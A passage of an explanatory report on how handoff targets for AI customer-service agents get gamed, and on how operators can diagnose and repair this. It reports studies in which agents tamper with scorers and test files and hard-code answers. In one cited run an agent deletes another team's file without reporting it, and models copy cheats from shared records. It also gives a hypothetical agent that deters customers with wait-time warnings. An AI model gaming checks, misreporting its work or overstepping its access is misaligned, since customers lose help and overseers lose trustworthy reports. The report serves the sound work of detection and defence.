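Measuring improvement requires a causal model because it compares what happened with what would have happened under another rule. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose we know that handoffs and customer frustration are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We ask a designer for a rule that reduces frustration when people can change only handoffs. If handoffs cause frustration, and changing them can reduce it on average, such a rule exists and the designer will find it. If frustration causes handoffs instead, no such rule exists, and the designer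 must report failure. The designer's answer therefore reveals the direction of causation, which we generally can't learn from records alone.

Operators needn't give up on incentives because of the proof. Miller and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents causal modelling, and researchers have since found ways to do it. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some researchers experiment with the rule as they go, and others use published rules as instruments, which are outside sources of variation that reveal cause and effect. A support operator could introduce the bonus in a random half of its teams and review solved cases in all of them. If handoffs fall in the teams with the bonus but the solved rate doesn't rise, the bonus is at best saving staff time.

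Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based on a measure that doesn't cause the goal can still encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change the measure also changes a real cause of the goal. This is useful for operators that can't easily stop using the handoff rate. If software logs every transfer and nobody can move the button without approval, relabelling transfers and hiding the button become harder. Making the agent better at solving problems may then be the easiest remaining way to earn the bonus.

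### Complaints and laws about reaching a person

Regulators had noticed customers getting stuck with chatbots before language models became common in customer service. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It drew on complaints from customers who couldn't get a useful answer or reach a person, and described some as caught in "doom loops" of repetitive replies. Such complaints reveal failures that a bank's containment rate would count as successes, but they can't show how common those failures were, because most people who give up don't complain.

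Some laws now limit how much a company can keep customers from reaching its staff. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance applies when a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract, and gives customers the right to reach a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. California's upcoming 15-minute rule is broader.

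A legal time limit is also a target, and the English hospitals show that targets can be gamed. A company could have someone pick up at minute 14 and then put the caller back on hold. A company that wants to meet the purpose of the limit should measure the time until the caller reaches a person who can deal with the problem.

### Models that game a target without retraining

A language model can also respond to a target in its instructions. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen while a model is in use. In the paper's example, a model trying to increase engagement on Twitter looks at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises engagement but also toxicity. The model's behaviour changes without retraining because the feedback reaches it through the text it reads.

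A support agent that has access to its own handoff count might detect that customers stop asking for a person after hearing about a 40-minute wait. It could then start mentioning the wait to every customer. Checks on the training data would not reveal this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, but tests from 2026 show that many current models exploit flaws in how their work is checked.

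The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured for 20 models as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

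Models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An operator should therefore check the model it plans to use, and check again when the supplier switches to another.

An average rate of gaming can also hide a higher rate on difficult tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a file containing the solution, so that software could record exactly when a model used one. They made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game. Most of the five models they tested cheated more often at each step. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, similarly found that models that almost never cheated on the standard versions of tasks requiring tools did so more often on harder versions.

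For a support agent, this would put most of the gaming in the hard cases, where customers most need a person. If an agent gamed 8% of the conversations in the running example and all of them were hard, it would be gaming a fifth of the hard cases, and a test on easy requests such as parcel tracking would not detect any of it.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. There is the same kind of gap between contained and solved conversations. Detailed prohibitions with a threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating took a different form, as models searched the web less and probed the testing system more.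 Four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, but each had only 23 attempts per set of instructions, so this could be chance.

Roth and colleagues also found that an explicit ban reduced cheating without eliminating it. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect, and two models cheated less under pressure. So an operator probably can't predict how an agent will respond to an urgent tone about handoffs. Leaving the target out of the instructions is safer, since the agent needs the criteria for transferring a customer but not the company's quota.

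Memory makes the problem worse. When three of the models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, those that had used the solution file once nearly always used it again. Cheating once could make a model more willing to cheat, or the model could simply remember where to find the file.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 17 experiments that varied what agents saw in a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

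Many support agents draw on notes or transcripts from earlier conversations. If a record shows an agent wearing a customer down until he leaves, other agents may copy it, even if it carries a warning not to. An operator that finds one should delete it from the shared records and keep a copy elsewhere.

None of these experiments tested support agents, and most deliberately made shortcuts available, so their rates of gaming don't indicate how often a deployed agent will game its handoff count. Evidence from real use is mostly anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, and an automatic classifier labelled 87 of them as faking a metric. The published reports come from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News, where a bank's customers are unlikely to post.

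Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. All five models cheated in security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to read the other models' reasoning and actions and flag anything the rules prohibited. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

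Removing the opportunity to game the metric seems to work better. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (88%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. In a support operation, the equivalent is to take record-keeping away from the agent. The phone or chat system should record transfers, requests for a person should go into a log the agent can't edit, and the agent shouldn't be able to close a conversation while such a request is open.

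## Finding out which failure has occurred and repairing it

When an operator's handoff rate falls but its solved rate doesn't rise, the cause may be any of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, or a harmless change such as the agent keeping easy conversations it used to transfer. The solved rate may also have fallen by too little for a monthly review to detect. The operator therefore has to test for each failure separately.

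### What each failure predicts

| Test | Regressional | Causal | Extremal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the chosen version on new conversations | Drop in handoffs shrinks | Drop persists | Drop persists | Drop persists while the incentive does |
| Randomise transfers in the affected conversations | Keeping them does no harm | Keeping them doesn't help, and may do harm | Keeping them does harm at the current setting | Depends on the tactic |
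| Repeat the randomised test at milder settings | Same result | Same result | Keeping them helps | Depends on the tactic |
| Compare results before and after someone learned of the target | No break | No break | No break | A break, mainly among those who gain |

Retesting the winning version on new conversations shows whether luck exaggerated its drop in handoff rate. In the trial of 20 versions, the winner's measured drop of 2.64 points should shrink to about 1.32. If a drop shrinks roughly as much as the shrinkage factor predicts, luck is enough to explain it. If it shrinks much more, something has probably changed since the trial; for example, customers may have learned to type "human". This test can't detect a broken transfer button, which lowers the rate in every new sample too.

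If the drop is real, a randomised test near the transfer threshold shows whether it helps customers, which past records can't do.

Repeating that test at several thresholds separates causal from extremal failures. In the short-staffed version of the example, keeping another conversation helps while easy cases remain but does harm once they run out. This reversal indicates an extremal failure. When the company has enough staff, keeping a hard case does harm at every threshold, so the failure is causal and no milder setting would have worked.

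For adversarial failures, the operator needs to know who learned of the target and when. It can compare teams that earn a bonus with teams that don't, and check the reported transfers against the phone or chat system's own log. If outsiders may also have influenced the training data, it can run the previous version of the agent on a random share of current conversations. A problem that appears only with the new version suggests that the cause is what the agent learned, while one that appears with both suggests that the cause is the people or records around the agent.

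Checking the log takes very little time, so it makes sense to do that first.

### A case with two failures

Suppose the company launches a new version of its agent, which had a handoff rate of 35% in its trial. In the same month, it starts paying team managers for each point their handoff rate falls. A month later, the dashboard shows a rate of 31%. Reviewers judge 400 conversations and put the solved rate at 82%, which is within sampling error of the earlier 83%. On these figures, handoffs have fallen by 9 points without harming customers.

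The chat system's log shows 3,500 transfers, while the dashboard shows 3,100. The other 400 appear as "scheduled callbacks", a category that nobody used before the bonus began. Teams that can't earn the bonus have logged none. Gaming therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points.

The other 5 points of the drop are real, so the operator has reason to keep investigating, even though imaginary reductions in handoffs wouldn't raise the solved rate. The logged handoff rate was 35% again the following month, as in the trial, so luck explains little of the drop.

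The new version transfers a customer to a person at the third request, whereas the old one did so at the second. This affects 500 conversations a month. In a randomised test like the earlier one, staff solve 70 out of 100 and the agent 30 out of 100, so the new rule has lowered the solved rate by about 2 points, to 81%. The monthly review was too small to detect the drop.

The operator then runs the same test on the other 500 hard cases, customers who ask only once and whom even the old version kept. The result is again 70 against 30. Keeping hard cases didn't help at the milder setting either, so this failure is causal rather than extremal.

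| Repair | True handoff rate | Reported handoff rate | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 31% | 81% |
| Correct the records | 35% | 35% | 81% |
| Restore the old transfer rule | 40% | 36% | 83% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 83% |

The table assumes that managers keep relabelling 400 transfers unless someone corrects the records. Correcting them does not help customers, and restoring the old rule leaves the staffing plan 400 conversations short. The second test also suggests that transferring customers at their first request would raise the solved rate to 85%, with a handoff rate of 45%. At the earlier values for solved cases and staff time, each extra transfer is worth more than it costs.

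### Objections to the four categories

One objection is that "adversarial" covers too much, including a manager who relabels transfers, a supplier who sells a useless add-on and a customer who immediately demands a person. The category also depends on who acts, whereas the others describe statistical relationships, so one event can belong to two categories. For example, the relabelling is adversarial because the manager does it for a bonus, and causal because it changes the proxy without affecting the goal.

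The causal and adversarial labels overlap, but this does little harm in practice. The adversarial label identifies whose incentives to change, and the causal label identifies which link broke. It would help, though, to distinguish parties who falsify records from parties who change how customers are treated. The operator can correct false records with a recount, but if customers were treated worse, it also has to find them and solve their problems.

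Another objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't what Goodhart meant, because he wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure, and in the regressional case nothing collapses. For example, tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person is rarely the best player, and both were true before any coach selected players by height. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, uses the same example but counts it as a failure, because height and skill are less closely correlated among very tall people.

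The critics seem to be right about Goodhart's sentence, but operators still need to recognise the effect. Otherwise, when a promised drop in handoffs doesn't happen, somebody will look for a nonexistent fault in the agent.

Gao and colleagues, who optimised written answers against a reward model, question the boundary between regressional and causal Goodhart, describing the causal kind as a generalisation of the regressional. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better, much as picking the highest of several noisy scores selects for luck. Regressional Goodhart is the special case in which the misleading feature is noise, which raises the score without improving quality. They would expect both failures to look alike in their data, with the true score rising more slowly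 than the proxy score.

This is reasonable for an experiment that tracks only two scores, but a support operator can do more. It can measure again, which removes the effect of luck but not a causal mistake, and it can randomise transfers. The consequences also differ. Because transfers help solve problems, a causal failure can lower the solved rate without any extremal effect, as it did in the case above.

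### Whether the distinctions change the repair

| Failure | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrink the forecast, or measure the winner again | A less impressive figure, or months of traffic |
| Causal | Set the transfer rule by a randomised test | Worse service for some customers during the test, and often more staff time afterwards |
| Extremal | Return to the last setting that helped, and limit further cuts or stop training earlier | Savings beyond that point |
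| Adversarial, in a deployed metric | Take transfers from the system log, and change what managers and suppliers earn | New contracts and less trust |
| Adversarial, in the training data | Remove the suspect labels and retrain | New labels, and a period on an older version |

The most useful things to find out are whether a gain was luck and whether anyone has changed their behaviour in response to the target. Checking for luck can save an operator from repairing an agent that works. Checking for a response to the target matters because retesting the agent won't help while a manager still earns money by relabelling transfers.

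Distinguishing causal from extremal failures matters less, because in both cases the operator should transfer more of the conversations that staff solve better, and the randomised test identifies those conversations. The distinction only determines whether a smaller cut in handoffs is worth keeping.

### Making the metric harder to game

Manheim describes several ways to make a metric harder to exploit. Most of them sacrifice some speed, simplicity, fairness or trust.

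People can't easily game a metric they don't know about, but secrecy works only if they understand the underlying goal. Otherwise, the rewards seem arbitrary. Secrecy also wears off, so Manheim considers it more useful for a metric that changes after each use, like an exam paper. A support operator could announce that it pays for solved problems but keep secret which conversations reviewers will sample.

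Choosing the measure at random makes gaming less profitable. In the earlier example of a $2,000 monthly bonus, a manager would relabel up to 200 transfers at a cost of $10 each. If the company instead draws one of three measures at the end of each month and bases the bonus on it, relabelling pays off only a third of the time. The expected gain falls to $667, which covers at most 66 transfers. But honest managers may see the draw as unfair, and random weights reflect the operator's goal less closely than chosen ones.

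The operator can also diversify by adding measures. Manheim points out that judging a school equally on reading and arithmetic gives science a weight of zero, so even a rough measure of a neglected subject can help. But each new measure needs its own check for gaming, and measures that people can exploit in the same way add little protection. For example, handoff rate, containment rate and average call length can all improve when an agent drives customers away, while a reviewed solved rate does not.

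Specification after the fact means deciding part of the metric once the results are known. The company could announce five measures and decide at the end of the quarter how much each counts. Managers have less reason to manipulate a measure if they know it may count for nothing when it looks suspicious. The drawbacks are late feedback, apparent unfairness and a new opportunity for favouritism, so Manheim suggests giving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved.

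An operator can reduce the pressure by paying managers for meeting a standard instead of for every further improvement. A bonus for keeping the handoff rate below 40% gives them no reason to push for 25%. But a limit can become a target too. In Manheim's example from aviation, a cap on crews' duty hours led airlines to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

It also helps to ask in advance how someone could meet the target without helping anyone, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. This would probably have exposed the "scheduled callbacks" within an hour. But Manheim warns that people often do it badly and that rules written in response can become too rigid.

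Manheim allows that it is sometimes best not to use a metric at all. For handoffs, it seems better to keep measuring the rate, which the company needs for staffing, but to stop paying anyone for lowering it.

### Scoring each handoff

An operator can judge whether handoffs were warranted instead of counting them, and track precision (the share of the agent's handoffs that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted handoffs that the agent made). In the running example, the hard cases warrant a handoff.

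| Agent | Handoff rate | Precision | Recall | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Keeps 500 more hard cases | 35% | 86% | 75% | 81% |
| Keeps 500 more easy cases | 35% | 100% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Transfers all hard cases and no easy ones | 40% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Transfers nobody | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 69% |

The two agents with a handoff rate of 35% are now easy to tell apart. Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because reviewers have to find the missed handoffs among the conversations that the agent kept. At the start, 500 of the 6,000 kept conversations were hard. A review of 400 of them would find about 33 hard ones, which gives an estimated recall of roughly 84% to 91%.

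*Helping Customers in Distress* reports precision and recall above 90% for part of a fraud-triage agent at the British bank NatWest. This separate component watches for situations that call for another channel, such as signs that a customer is vulnerable. The researchers tested it with prepared trigger phrases, so the figures measure how well it recognises the situations its designers had listed, but real customers may need a person for other reasons.

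Reviewing enough conversations by hand is expensive, so operators may want a language model to judge them. At NatWest, an automated judge agreed with experts between 79% and 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. These were yes-or-no ratings, so random answers would agree with the experts about half the time. This weakness is serious because frustration is a common reason for a handoff.

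*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested models on a more precise rule. An agent should escalate a support conversation once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, judged only 56% of conversations correctly when given the rule as a prompt. Two larger reasoning models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 89% and 78%. The small model reached 82% with the paper's method, which splits a policy into narrow questions and combines the answers with ordinary code.

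Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. On a different task, matching a user's message to items on a screen, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 26%. Two open models running the split version of the policy changed their answers on 5% to 7% of examples.

Even a judge with 89% accuracy can badly overcount missed handoffs when they are rare. Suppose a judge is right 89% of the time about both easy and hard cases. Among the 6,000 conversations that the agent kept, it would correctly flag 445 of the 500 hard ones but also wrongly flag 605 easy ones. The company would think it had missed 1,050 handoffs instead of 500, and would estimate a recall of 75% instead of 87.5%. If the agent kept 500 more hard cases, estimated recall would fall to 65%, so the company could still detect the decline. Automated judges are therefore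 safer for comparing versions than for measuring how well one version performs, provided that their error rates stay the same.

Combining several judges may help a little. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates many automated measures and uses regression to weight them against fewer than 100 human ratings. Agreement with people is reported as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, combining measures raised τ from 0.26 to 0.32 with one model and from 0.33 to 0.34 with another. The second gain is small enough to be chance, and all four values show considerable disagreement with people.

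### Giving the agent another way out

An agent may game its metric because it can't complete the task honestly and has no accepted way to report this. Gomez (2026) tested this idea on coding agents in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Eight models tried nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty, for instance because they rejected correct solutions. An agent counted as hacking if it hard-coded the expected answers or altered the test files.

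The experiment varied whether agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority and whether they had a written policy prohibiting the two kinds of hacking. Each combination had 360 runs.

| Condition | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the share of problems solved didn't detectably change. The two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases, and one of them hacked more with either measure alone than with neither. On average, the two measures seem to work fairly independently. The tool alone left 64% of the hacking and the policy alone left 41%, so if their effects were independent, both together would leave about 26%, or 6.2% of runs, which is close to the 5.3% that Gomez found.

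Agents often noticed a fault without reporting it. They raised some concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 12%. These figures cover all the runs, including some with only a one-line warning against hacking. Of the 154 reports agents made with the reporting tool, 153 correctly identified the fault.

The experiment can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of being told to use it, because the instructions said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. All nine problems came from one programming benchmark, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in customer service.

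The general lesson probably carries over, but a coding agent could report a fault and still submit a solution, while a support agent usually deals with an impossible case by handing it off. An operator that penalises handoffs therefore discourages what Gomez's experiment encouraged. The operator could add a separate tool for reporting problems such as a broken refund system or contradictory rules, and leave these reports out of the handoff count. The customer would still need help, so a report shouldn't replace a warranted transfer. The written policy could also prohibit specific tactics, such as asking again for an order number that the customer has already given.

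### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

Training stores what an agent learns in millions or billions of numerical weights, which people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried improving the agent's written instructions instead of its weights. One language model does the task, and a second reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions. The software keeps revisions that score better.

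The experiments used three tasks with flawed rewards. In a quiz, half the questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured that answer. In another task, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users. In a word puzzle, users asked the model to criticise its own answer, but doing so tended to lower the model's score.

When optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the hack openly. Instructions for the word puzzle, for example, told the model never to express doubt about its answer. For 93% of the hacked answers in that task, an automated monitor found the hack in the instructions when the optimiser had been told to look for hacks. When it hadn't, the figure was 32%, though this comes from a single optimisation run. For models trained in the usual way with similar hacking rates, the monitor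 found the hack in their written reasoning only 1% of the time.

Deleting the offending instructions also helped, but in the word puzzle the editing model needed a description of the specific hack. With that description, it reduced the hacking rate from 47% to 25%. With only a general definition of hacking, it reduced the rate to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because the general definition didn't mention that users had asked for criticism. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

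This approach could suit customer service, since operators can often change an agent's instructions without retraining it. If an optimiser lowers the handoff rate by adding "mention the 40-minute wait whenever a customer asks for a person", a manager can read that line and delete it. The manager should know which cases the company wants staff to handle. Otherwise, a line such as "settle fraud claims without a transfer" might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. An operator that buys its agent from a supplier would need a contractual right to see the instructions.

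Readable instructions may not mention a bad habit the model already had, and in rare cases the optimised prompts caused hacking indirectly, without describing it. Biddulph and Carroll also tested only one model on the tasks, and chose hacks simple enough to need no written reasoning. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched the reward from ordinary training. For a support operator that might be acceptable, since some of the extra reward could come from hacking.
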